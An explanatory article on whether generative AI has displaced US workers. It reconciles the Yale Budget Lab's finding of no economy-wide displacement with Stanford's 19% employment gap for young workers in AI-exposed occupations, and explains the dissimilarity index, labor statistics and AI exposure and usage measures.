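# The Yale finding of no mass AI displacement in the US labor market, and the 19% employment gap among young workers

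## What was reported, and which study each figure comes from

Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have tried to measure whether generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, takes work away from people. Two results dominate the discussion in the United States. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center at Yale University, found no mass displacement of workers across the economy. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly AI-exposed occupations is about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. An occupation is "exposed" to the extent that AI could do or speed up its tasks, whether or not anyone uses it that way yet.

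The results come from separate teams using separate data. The Stanford researchers, like the Yale team, see no widespread displacement nationally.

### The Yale finding and its age

The Yale result was in the news again in September 2026, including in Darth Sahara's *ИИ пока не изменил рынок труда США* (2026) ("AI has not yet changed the US labor market"), which the Russian technology site iXBT published on 20 September. The article reports that the Budget Lab found no link between its measures of AI's reach into occupations and the trends in employment or unemployment over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in some earlier periods, but the speed-up had begun before AI came into wide use. The article also includes the researchers' caution that the finding concerns the economy as a whole, and that AI may still have affected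 particular occupations, companies or groups of workers. It does not mention the 19% figure.

The data run for 33 months from November 2022, to August 2025, so the September 2026 story described a period that had ended about a year earlier. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) had reported the same results on 2 October 2025, including the remark that the faster change in occupations was small and began before AI was widely used. Datamation names the study as *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, which Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee released on 1 October 2025. Darth Sahara credits a news aggregator, Let's Data Science, and the year-old findings may have looked new because they were retold second-hand.

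Gimbel heads the Budget Lab, and Kinder is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Their summary, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, bases the conclusion on two observations. The shares of workers in occupations with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady since ChatGPT's release, and exposed occupations did not account for a growing share of the unemployed. They add that their method would detect widespread disruption but might miss smaller effects, which they compare to "a small fire starting on the stove." They say their results are consistent with early evidence that AI may be contributing to unemployment among early-career workers, and equally consistent with evidence that a weakening labor market is hurting them.

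The study had also resurfaced before September 2026. In February, Rogelberg (2026) cited "a recent report" from the Budget Lab in the Fortune article *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, and quoted the report's line that anxiety about AI and jobs "remains largely speculative". Futurism had quoted the same line when the 33-month study was new. Rogelberg added a new interview with Gimbel, who warned that "any of this can change" and named a recession as the next big test, since it could push firms to adopt AI on a large scale.

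The Budget Lab had promised to repeat the analysis every month, and the press covered later versions. In June 2026 Business Insider reported that the lab saw "no connection" between AI usage and changes in employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* also reported that people from highly exposed occupations were not unemployed for markedly longer or shorter than others, and that AI had changed the content of jobs more than it had eliminated them. In the most recent version, dated 14 October 2026, the lab again found no connection with employment or unemployment, and shifts in the mix of occupations still did not clearly track AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

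The September story was out of date, but the lab has not withdrawn its conclusion. The later coverage in EconoTimes gives no figures and omits the month in which the October data end, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the measures moved during the year. That matters because the Stanford gap grew over much the same period.

### The Stanford figure

The 19% figure dates from 12 August 2026, when the Stanford lab released a revision of a paper first circulated a year earlier. The announcement, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), reports in its full title that the employment gap for young workers "has widened to 19%". The absence of economy-wide displacement is the first of the six facts the authors list, and the gap among young workers is the second. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

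The full paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), uses pay records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million people in the United States. In the authors' sample, total employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%. The authors cite the Yale study as consistent with this.

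Earlier versions of the paper had different headline figures. The first, with data to July 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%. The November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), reported 16%, with data to September. Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at individual firms. The 19% figure is a simpler comparison without that adjustment, so it isn't directly comparable with them. On the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Nearly all of that increase came after the 33 months covered by the original Yale study.

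The Stanford researchers describe their facts as patterns and say they do not estimate how much of the gap AI caused. The 19% figure is a shortfall relative to a comparison group. Employment among these young workers fell by about 11%, while employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The headline "AI cuts young workers' jobs by 19%" would therefore overstate the fall and make a causal claim that the researchers do not.

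### The forecasts

Both teams were working after a widely relevant forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The Stanford authors cited the first part of that forecast in their 2025 version as an example of the concern they meant to test.

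The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the official jobs report for October 2026, puts the labor force at 170.7 million people, of whom 7.1 million were unemployed. An unemployment rate of 10% would mean about 17 million people out of work, and 20% would mean about 34 million. Amodei's prediction covers the period until May 2030, so studies of the years to 2026 cannot refute it. They can only test whether a change of that size has begun.

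Amodei's position has shifted since, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI acts as a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that when AI takes over 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and their output multiplies. By June he was arguing that large and lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay saying that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far and did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

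Others have forecast smaller losses, or losses confined to some groups. Goldman Sachs researchers estimated that AI could displace 6% to 7% of the US workforce, according to the Financial Times' *AI is not killing jobs, finds new US study*, though they expected the effect to be "transitory". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that AI will eliminate some types of job, such as customer service. In 2026 Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, worried that the year's college graduates could face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, quote that warning but report no spike in the graduates' unemployment that summer.

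The Financial Times cites a British Standards Institution survey of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries, 39% of whom said AI had led them to cut entry-level roles. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, told the newspaper that AI companies have a motive to attract attention because they want others to build the computing capacity they need. The companies' forecasts could still be correct, but their motive to exaggerate is a good reason to look at employment records instead of executives' statements.

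### How the statistics work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as employed if they did any paid work at all in a given week of the month, or worked in their own business, or put in at least 15 unpaid hours in a family one. To count as unemployed, a person must have had no work that week, have been available for it, and have actively looked for a job in the preceding four weeks (people awaiting recall from a layoff need not look). The two groups together make up the labor force, and

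$$\text{unemployment rate} = \frac{\text{unemployed}}{\text{employed} + \text{unemployed}}.$$

In October 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.1%, with 7.07 million people unemployed in a labor force of 170.68 million. Another 6.0 million people wanted a job but were not counted in the labor force because they had not looked recently or could not have started one. If all of them had counted as unemployed, the rate would have been about 7.4%. The unemployment rate therefore falls when an unemployed graduate stops looking for work, and a graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed just like one who joins a law firm.

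These definitions come from the household survey, the Current Population Survey (CPS), in which the Census Bureau interviews about 60,000 households a month. It covers the self-employed and farm workers, and it records age and occupation, so the Yale team could use it to track the mix of occupations. The government also runs a monthly establishment survey, which uses payroll records from about 119,000 businesses and public agencies. That survey counts jobs instead of people, so someone with two jobs appears twice. It sorts jobs by industry, so a programmer on a hospital's payroll appears under health care.

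The establishment survey measures total employment much more precisely than the household survey. A monthly change of about 122,000 jobs is statistically significant in the establishment survey, compared with about 650,000 in the household survey. The two can also point in different directions. In November 2026 payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall in unemployment to the roughly 178,000 people who left the labor force. The loss of 6,000 jobs is far too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the payroll figure nor the unemployment rate is evidence for or against an effect of AI.

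ADP's records are also payroll data, but they come from a private company and follow individual workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used only full-time employees of firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. The advantage of this data is its size. They say the official sources either lack the information they need or are too imprecise for a group as narrow as 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations. However, ADP's clients are not a random sample of American employers.

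Every figure about "exposed occupations" also depends on the government's Standard Occupational Classification, which gives each occupation a code. Researchers attach their AI exposure scores to those codes. ADP assigns the codes to the job titles in its records using job descriptions and industry data. Titles are missing for roughly 30% of the Stanford sample, and where possible the researchers fill the gaps with the same worker's code from another month. They report that this step barely affects the results. An occupation's code stays the same when its work changes, so the codes don't capture those changes.

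### Four meanings of "displacement"

People who argue over whether AI displaces workers are often talking about different events. The simplest is a layoff, in which an employer dismisses someone because AI now does the work. The household survey counts a dismissed worker who then looks for a new job as a "job loser". Job losers and people whose temporary jobs had ended made up about 45% of the unemployed in October 2026.

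A drop in hiring is much harder to observe than layoffs. If a firm that used to hire ten junior analysts a year hires six, nobody is dismissed, so no count of layoffs includes the four who miss out. They may find other work, go back to university, or join the 778,000 people whom the October report lists as unemployed "new entrants". Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap among young workers mainly to reduced hiring, and little of it to workers leaving their employers.

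A job can also survive while its tasks change. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labor economist Guy Berger expects more disruption within roles than across them, and says workers will often find it unpleasant. The June coverage of the Yale tracker also suggested more change within roles than across them.

Finally, AI may lower what a job pays. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reports that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations with heavy AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find nearly the reverse among young workers, with employment adjusting while base pay has so far changed little. Reduced hiring can also lower pay by pushing people into lower-paying work. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption*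 (2026) reports that among new graduates from the most AI-exposed college majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

The word "displacement" is best kept for layoffs and missing hires that happen because AI does the work. This is close to what the Yale researchers set out to detect. A CNN report carried by the broadcaster KEYT quotes their aim of testing whether AI is moving workers from one job to another, automating them out of work or creating new jobs. Any of these, on a large enough scale, would change how many people work in each occupation. Those numbers would not change if a bookkeeper kept the same job title but did different work for less money.

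## Occupational mix and how fast it has changed

In their first test, the Yale researchers compared the number of people in each occupation before and after ChatGPT's release. Gimbel told Rogelberg that if AI were having a big effect, there would be massive changes in the mix of jobs people hold and in how long people from jobs exposed to AI stay unemployed.

### The dissimilarity index

The calculation starts from a base month, in which one works out each occupation's share of all workers. One does the same for a later month, subtracts, ignores whether each difference is a gain or a loss, and adds the differences up. Half of that total is the dissimilarity index. Datamation identifies this as the measure in the Yale study. Language Log's *AI*, a post on a linguistics blog, describes most of the study's charts as smoothed curves of the index, drawn from several base dates and for several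 industries. The standard formula is

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| s_{i,t} - s_{i,0} \right|,$$

where $s_{i,0}$ is occupation $i$'s share of workers in the base month and $s_{i,t}$ is its share in month $t$.

Suppose an economy has three occupations, with 50%, 30% and 20% of workers in the base month and 46%, 32% and 22% later. The changes are −4, +2 and +2 percentage points. Without their signs, they add up to 8. Every point that one occupation loses is gained by another, so we halve the total to avoid counting the same shift twice, which makes $D$ 4%. At least 4% of workers would have to change occupation to turn the first mix into the second. With about 163.6 million people employed in October 2026, each percentage point of the index corresponds to about 1.6 million workers.

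The index measures change in the occupational mix, not how many people switched occupations. If a teacher and a nurse trade careers, the mix stays the same and $D$ does not move, so the true share of workers who switched could be far higher than $D$. The mix can also change when nobody switches, for example when secretaries retire and school leavers become care workers. Some press accounts got this wrong. *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* (Urwin, 2025) presents the figures as the percentage of workers who changed occupations, and CFO Brew's *AI’s changes to the labor market may be slow in coming* (2025) defines the occupational mix as the percentage who "lost, gained, or changed jobs".

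The index also depends on how finely the researchers divide occupations. If we merge the first two occupations in the example, the shares go from 80% and 20% to 78% and 22%, and $D$ drops from 4% to 2%. Merging occupations can lower the index but never raise it. Levels of $D$ are therefore not comparable between studies that use different lists of occupations.

### Computers, the internet and ChatGPT

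The occupational mix is always changing, so a value of $D$ means little without a comparison. The Yale team compared the period since November 2022 with the first years of two earlier technologies. Jed Kolko, an economist who reviewed the research for Brookings in 2026, gives the starting years as 1984 for commercial computers and 1996 for the commercial internet.

The mix changed slightly faster after ChatGPT's release than after either of those dates. CFO Brew puts the difference from the first years of the internet at 1%, which on this index means one percentage point, or about 1.6 million workers at current employment.

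Press reports give conflicting levels behind that difference. Urwin gives just under 5% for the 33 months after ChatGPT, about 6% for computers and just over 7% for the internet, which would make the ChatGPT period the slowest of the three. But the study's researchers wrote for Brookings that the mix had changed "marginally faster" in the ChatGPT era, and Urwin later repeats that the change was one point larger than in the internet period. Urwin may have read the older curves at a later month, when the index had more time to grow. The one-point difference is the safer figure to use.

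The Yale researchers do not attribute the extra point to AI because most of the shifts in the mix had begun by 2021, according to *The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us* (Nolan, 2025). The base date matters because every change measured from November 2022 comes after ChatGPT's release and is easy to read as a consequence of it. If the curve starts in 2021 instead, an effect of AI should make it steeper after November 2022. Nolan reports that recent changes looked no more dramatic than those already in progress, and Kolko, writing with about three years of data, also saw no acceleration after the release.

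In February 2026, Rogelberg reported that the rate of change in the occupational mix had still not risen enough to signal a massive shift. The October update did not change that conclusion.

The timing is a good reason not to attribute the whole speed-up to AI, but it is weaker evidence that AI contributed nothing. The pandemic disrupted the occupational mix in 2020 and 2021, and one would expect that disruption to fade. If it faded while the mix kept changing at the same pace, something else took its place. AI is one candidate, but there are others. Roytburg (2025), in *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real*, quotes Gimbel listing a slowing economy, an aging population and a decline in immigration as the biggest forces on the labor market.

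Some of the faster change also began well before the pandemic. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, point to retail, where the number of sales workers fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023 while the economy added more than 19 million jobs. They suspect that AI played a part in the decline, in the form of the predictive algorithms that online retailers had used since at least the mid-2010s to set prices, recommend products and manage stock. So the faster change in the mix predates generative AI, but older forms of AI may have contributed to it.

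### Industries and recent graduates

An average over the whole economy could hide a large change in one part of it, so the Yale team also calculated the index within industries. Datamation reports that the occupational mix had shifted more than in the economy overall in three industries: information (which includes publishing, software and telecommunications), financial activities, and professional and business services. AI could do or speed up a lot of the work in all three. Information had the largest shift, which Urwin puts at 14% after 33 months.

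The trends in these industries began before ChatGPT, although the pattern looks like what one would expect if AI were changing white-collar work first. The information industry's mix has also long been volatile, and its index had moved about as much over comparable stretches that began in 2021 or early 2022. The index doesn't show which occupations grew or shrank. A value of 14% could reflect publishers shedding editors or software firms adding engineers, and telling these apart would require the individual occupations' shares. The index also doesn't capture a decline in the industry as a whole, because the mix would stay the same if every occupation shrank by the same proportion.

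To study recent graduates, the researchers used the index to compare the jobs of college graduates aged 20 to 24 with those of graduates aged 25 to 34 at the same date, rather than one group's jobs at two dates. If AI closes off the occupations in which graduates usually start, the younger group should work in different jobs from the older one, and the index should rise.

The difference in occupational mix between recent and older college graduates rose a little, though Urwin describes it as staying mostly between 30% and 33%. That level is unremarkable, since people in their first job after college have always done different work from people ten years older. The authors again said the rise could reflect either an early effect of AI or a weaker labor market. Nolan relates that the latter includes how employers and job-seekers react to talk of AI replacing workers. A weak market would widen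 the difference even without AI, because when firms stop hiring, graduates who already have professional jobs mostly keep them, while new graduates take work in shops and restaurants.

There is a further problem, which is the small CPS sample for groups this narrow. Even in the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, the statistical uncertainty appears to be quite large, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) noted. Small samples do more than blur the dissimilarity index. They push it up. Because the formula ignores signs, random errors in the shares cannot cancel out, and every error adds to the total. For two independent random samples of $n$ workers each, drawn from the same population and spread evenly over $k$ occupations, the expected value of the index is roughly

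$$D_{\text{noise}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}.$$

Even if two groups have exactly the same occupational mix, sampling error alone would produce an index of about 18% with 100 occupations and 1,000 workers in each sample. With 50,000 workers in each sample, it would produce about 2.5%. The actual survey is more complicated, and smoothing the curves over several months reduces the error, but a movement of two or three points among young graduates is still weak evidence for anything. If fewer graduates answered the survey, the index would rise even if nobody's career had changed. Sampling error probably also explains some of the high figure in the information industry, which employs far fewer people than the whole economy. Comparisons between periods for the whole economy are more reliable, because the samples are large and the error should be similar in each period.

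The graduate comparison is the part of the Yale team's work on occupational mix that comes closest to the question the Stanford researchers asked, but it also has the least data.

### Changes that leave the index at zero

The index $D$ describes only people who have jobs, so it is zero if every occupation loses 10% of its jobs. In the three-occupation example, employment falls from 50, 30 and 20 workers to 45, 27 and 18. One worker in ten is out of work, but the shares are still 50%, 30% and 20%. Language Log notes that "unemployed" does not seem to be one of the occupations in the data.

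Job losses of that size would show up clearly in the unemployment rate, which is one reason the Yale team did not rely on the occupational mix alone. Losses are also unlikely to fall so evenly. The index responds well to losses concentrated in a few occupations. If an occupation with 10% of all workers loses half its jobs and the others stay the same size, $D$ is about 4.7%. But evenly spread losses are more plausible for AI than for earlier machines such as the power loom, which replaced weavers. Amodei has described AI as a general substitute for human labor, and the more general the substitution, the less it changes the mix.

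Robert Atkinson and John Wu avoided this problem by using numbers of jobs instead of shares in *False Alarmism* (2017), a history of occupational change from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors faster technological innovation. Conversable Economist's *Is Job Disruption Historically Low in the US Economy?* (2017) quotes their definition, which adds the jobs gained in growing occupations to the jobs lost in declining ones. This measure fully counts a uniform 10% loss of jobs across all occupations. But it also counts ordinary growth as disruption, so a country whose population grew by 10% would appear highly disrupted even if every occupation grew at the same rate.

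The second hard case matters more for reconciling the Yale and Stanford results. Suppose there are 1,000 programmers, of whom 200 are under 26. Firms stop hiring beginners and hire experienced people instead, and a few years later there are still 1,000 programmers, but only 100 are under 26. Half of the jobs for young programmers have gone, but the occupation's share of employment has not changed, so it contributes zero to the index. This is close to the pattern in the ADP payroll data, where employment grew in the most exposed occupations as a whole but fell among their youngest workers. A low value of $D$ for the whole economy is therefore no evidence against the Stanford gap. The comparison of younger and older graduates could pick up such a change, because the older graduates would still be programmers while the younger ones would have other jobs, but it would leave out young people who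 found no work at all.

The index does not capture changes within a job either. Radiologists now rely heavily on AI imaging tools, and Gimbel told Roytburg that radiologists are more numerous and better paid than ever. Only the growth in their numbers affects the index. Friedman, a critic of the study, mainly objects that AI has changed work and economists' tools cannot detect the change. He is right about the index, but workers whose jobs change in this way keep their jobs, so his objection does not count against the finding of no mass displacement. It will matter more if Berger is right about where most of the disruption will happen.

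### Changes that count whatever their cause

The index can also be high for reasons unrelated to AI. A tariff that closes a factory moves it as much as a chatbot that replaces the same number of clerks. A pandemic also moves it. Deming and colleagues show that employment in food service and personal care fell rapidly in 2020 and had only partly recovered by 2024. Both the fall and the recovery can count as changes in the mix, depending on the base date. Language Log suggests that the 2025 cuts to the federal workforce may also have been large enough to show up in the index.

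It is tempting to conclude that the observed change is at least a ceiling on AI's effect: if the mix has moved by 4 points for all reasons together, AI cannot have moved it by more than 4. That does not follow, because different causes can pull in opposite directions. Call the distance between the base mix and the mix that would have existed without AI $D_{\text{other}}$, and the distance between that hypothetical mix and the actual one $D_{\text{AI}}$. The index behaves like an ordinary distance, so

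$$\left| D_{\text{observed}} - D_{\text{other}} \right| \le D_{\text{AI}} \le D_{\text{observed}} + D_{\text{other}}.$$

If the observed change is 4 points and other forces alone would have produced 3, AI's effect could be anything from 1 point to 7. The high end would require other forces to have expanded the same occupations that AI shrank. This is possible, since technical jobs were growing fast before 2022, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for two large effects to cancel out across hundreds of occupations. Narrowing the range requires knowing which occupations grew, which shrank, and whether AI can do the work of those that shrank. The Yale team used estimates of AI exposure and AI use to examine this.

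### Whether the early internet years are a fair yardstick

The US occupational mix changed unusually slowly in the years after 1996. Deming and colleagues measured occupational change back to 1880, using about 20 broad groups. Their measure, "churn", is the sum of the absolute changes in employment share without the halving, so it is twice $D$. For example, sales occupations fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment between 2012 and 2022, contributing 1.7 points to churn, while business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, contributing 1.4.

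The most turbulent period by this measure was 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points in those three decades, and the share in transportation occupations fell from 15% to 8% as cars displaced the railroads. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the most stable in the record. ITIF had earlier reached a similar result with its job-based measure, which covered 1850 to 2015 and was at a historic low at the end of that period.

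In most decades of American history, the occupational mix would have changed faster than it did in the internet years. That makes the faster change in the ChatGPT period less alarming. It also makes the small difference between the two periods more reassuring, because mass displacement of workers should have produced a gap much larger than one percentage point.

The comparison is also harder to interpret because the job markets and starting dates differ. People changed jobs readily during the late-1990s boom, whereas in 2025 economists including Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, described a "low-hire, low-fire" market. When few people start or leave jobs, the occupational mix has less opportunity to change, so the same technological pressure would move the index less. The starting dates differ because anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT from its first day, whereas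 offices had to buy computers and install cables. Month 33 of generative AI may therefore be a later stage of adoption than month 33 of the internet, and if so, one would expect more change by now. On the other hand, firms have been slow to build AI into their work, and the first three years of any of these technologies may be too early to see much change.

The main limitation of this comparison is that each period had its own recessions, recoveries and trade shocks, which affect both figures. The one-point difference therefore does not measure the effect of AI minus the effect of the internet. The comparison can show whether the labor market is changing extraordinarily fast, but not how much of that change AI caused.

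The middle of the twentieth century is a more demanding standard for judging mass displacement, and Kolko applies it in the review for Brookings. Between 2019, the last year before the pandemic, and 2024, the occupational mix changed faster than in several earlier decades, but less dramatically than in the 1910s, 1940s or 1950s, when workers moved from farms into factories and then into offices. On the faster change, he notes that AI was not the only thing that had happened since 2019. Deming and colleagues found that churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost every decade since the 1880s, yet churn from 2010 to 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s. A twelve-year window naturally contains more change than a nine-year one, but most of the increase must have come from 2020 to 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that period.

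## AI exposure and AI use

When an occupation shrinks, AI is a plausible cause only if it can do some of that occupation's work. Researchers judge this either by AI exposure, which concerns what AI could do, or by AI use, which is how much people in the occupation already do with it. The two can differ widely. For example, pharmacists at a hospital that bans chatbots may have highly exposed jobs but not use AI. The Yale team used both measures to look for effects, taking exposure scores from a paper led by OpenAI researchers and usage data from Anthropic.

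### How a list of tasks becomes a score

The exposure scores, which the Stanford team also used, come from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, released in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024. The paper started with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks.

Raters judged whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would let a person do a task in half the time or less with no loss of quality. A rating of E0 means that it would not. E1 means that a chatbot alone would be enough. E2 means that a chatbot alone would fall short, but that additional software running on the model could save the time. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks rated E1 plus half the share rated E2, with core tasks counting double:

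$$\beta = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(e_{1k} + 0.5\,e_{2k})}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here $e_{1k}$ is 1 if task $k$ is rated E1 and 0 otherwise, $e_{2k}$ is defined the same way for E2, and the weight $w_k$ is 2 for core tasks and 1 for supplemental ones.

Suppose a job has four core tasks and two supplemental ones, for a total weight of 10. The raters give E1 to one core and one supplemental task (weight 3), E2 to two core tasks (weight 4) and E0 to the rest. The E2 tasks, which need extra software, count half, so the score is (3 + 2)/10, or 50%. It would be 30% without the E2 tasks and 70% if they counted in full. For the average occupation, the human ratings give 14% without E2 tasks, 30% with half weight and 46% with full weight. Slightly more than half of the average half-weight score therefore depends on software beyond the chatbot.

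The authors call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". Their definition of exposure also doesn't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. If AI halves the time an accountant needs for a tax return, the firm can employ half as many accountants or take on twice as many clients, and the exposure score is the same either way.

Humans and GPT-4, OpenAI's own model, applied these rules. The human raters were the authors, along with contractors who had reviewed language models' answers for OpenAI. They knew the models well but not most of the occupations, and they mostly rated general activities without knowing which occupation they belonged to. One activity, "execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks at a window and an online merchant who e-mails confirmations. GPT-4 rated each task together with its occupation.

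The two sets of ratings agree for 80.8% of tasks on whether a chatbot alone would be enough (E1). But each set gives E1 to only about 15% of tasks, so assigning it at random at that rate would produce about 75% agreement. The correlation is just 0.22. It rises to 0.59 when E2 counts for half, and agreement is reportedly much closer for whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

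Even so, an occupation's score can depend heavily on the rater. GPT-4 ranked mathematicians first, with a score of 100%. They are not in the human raters' top five, which runs from survey researchers at 84.4% to animal scientists at 77.8%. The human raters did think that every one of a mathematician's tasks could take half the time with extra software, so E1 and E2 together cover all the tasks, and $\beta$ equals one half plus half the E1 share. A score of at most 77.8% therefore means that they gave E1 to no more than 56% of the tasks, while GPT-4 gave it to all of them. Mathematicians are too few to affect national totals, but a similar disagreement over a large occupation could move many workers from one exposure group to another.

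### Scores from abilities and from chat logs

An older index, published by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans in 2021, starts from abilities instead of tasks. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) describe the index and use it as their main measure in *AI and Jobs*, a study from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. Felten and colleagues took a set of AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, and asked about 2,000 online gig workers how closely each one related to the abilities listed in O\*NET. The answers add up to a score for each ability. An occupation's score is the average over its abilities, weighted by how prevalent and important each one is in the job.

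This procedure does not estimate time saved. It predates ChatGPT, so it covers AI in general rather than chatbots specifically. Genetic counselors and financial examiners are among the most exposed occupations on this index, and dancers and construction helpers are among the least. In GPT-4's ratings, blockchain engineers, court reporters and proofreaders rank just below the mathematicians. Both measures rank desk work above physical work, but they differ on which desk jobs are most exposed. Eloundou and colleagues found that an earlier, 2018 version of the Felten index did little to predict their own scores once they accounted for other measures.

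Usage data, by contrast, come from what people did. Anthropic matches conversations with its chatbot Claude to the tasks in O\*NET, then sorts them into automation and augmentation. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) explain in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* that automation includes "directive" conversations, in which a person hands over a task and takes the result, and "feedback loops", in which the person mainly reports how the last attempt went. In augmentation, the person works on the task with Claude, for instance by revising a draft with it or asking for an explanation. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found that augmentation is associated with higher wages and automation with lower ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work.

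*Working with AI* (2025) presents a similar measure from Microsoft, which sorts Bing Copilot conversations by work activity and separates the user's goal from the AI's action. When someone asks how to fix a printer, the user's goal is to repair it, and the AI's action is to explain how. A measure of goals would therefore assign the conversation to a different occupation than a measure of actions would.

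The Yale researchers found little correlation between the OpenAI exposure scores and the Claude data, according to their summary for Brookings. Coding dominated the Claude conversations, and writing was also overrepresented. The researchers say this is because Claude has a reputation for being good at both, and because both are easy to do with any chatbot. Law, finance and medicine have many exposed tasks, but privacy rules and liability hold back their use of AI. Kolko points out in a review for Brookings that several clerical occupations also rank high on exposure and low on use.

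Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a paper from Anthropic, report that Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97% of the tasks observed in Claude's logs as feasible for a language model. Only about half of all tasks have that rating, so the exposure scores are good at identifying tasks for which people don't use AI, but much worse at identifying those for which they do. Authorizing drug refills, for example, is rated as exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory never observed it in the logs.

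A newer comparison, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), looks more favorable to exposure scores, reporting a correlation of 0.64 between the Eloundou scores and Anthropic's "observed exposure" across 756 occupations. However, Massenkoff and McCrory built observed exposure by combining usage with theoretical capability, so some of the correlation comes from how they built the measure. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that such hybrid scores are not independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

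Chat logs also leave out much of how businesses use AI. Companies can connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), so that a program sends requests without an employee typing them. About half of the use of the Claude chatbot was augmentation, but 77% of the tasks that business customers ran through the API were automation. Some of that difference arises because a program that sends invoices to be sorted has no person present to discuss the answer. The 77% is a share of API tasks, not jobs, and some of those tasks may be work that no employee did before. Still, the Yale researchers think the biggest risk to jobs may come from firms that redesign whole workflows around AI. If so, data on chatbot use could understate the risk.

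### The Yale tests on exposed workers

The Yale team used exposure scores to check whether the jobs that AI can do are the ones disappearing, which the dissimilarity index cannot show. They divided workers into low, middle and high exposure groups and tracked each group's share of employment.

Datamation describes the shares as stable since early 2023, and Urwin describes them as almost the same in 2025 as in 2022. The only figure in the coverage is in a summary by the news aggregator Ground News, *AI is not yet replacing workers in the US, Yale study finds*, which puts about 18% of workers in the high-exposure group. That is about 29 million people at current employment. If employers had cut a tenth of those jobs and all other employment had stayed the same, the share would have dropped to about 16.5%.

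The ADP payroll data show a similar pattern. In July 2026 Bharat Chandar, one of the Stanford authors, presented charts of total employment by exposure group (*AI and Labor Market Trends*, Chandar (2026)) and described the gap between more and less exposed jobs as "not much". Because the payroll records agree with the CPS, a household survey, the stability is unlikely to be a quirk of that survey. Both teams used the same exposure scores, so the agreement doesn't make those scores more reliable.

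In the other Yale test, the researchers examined the unemployed. If AI were displacing workers, a growing share of the unemployed should come from exposed occupations. These workers should also accumulate among the long-term unemployed, because openings in their old occupations would be disappearing too. The researchers took the share of exposed tasks in each unemployed person's last occupation and averaged it by how long people had been out of work. Datamation gives averages of roughly 25% to 35%, with no upward trend for longer spells. That is close to the average across all occupations, which is 30% on the human ratings and 34% on GPT-4's, so the unemployed did not come disproportionately from exposed occupations.

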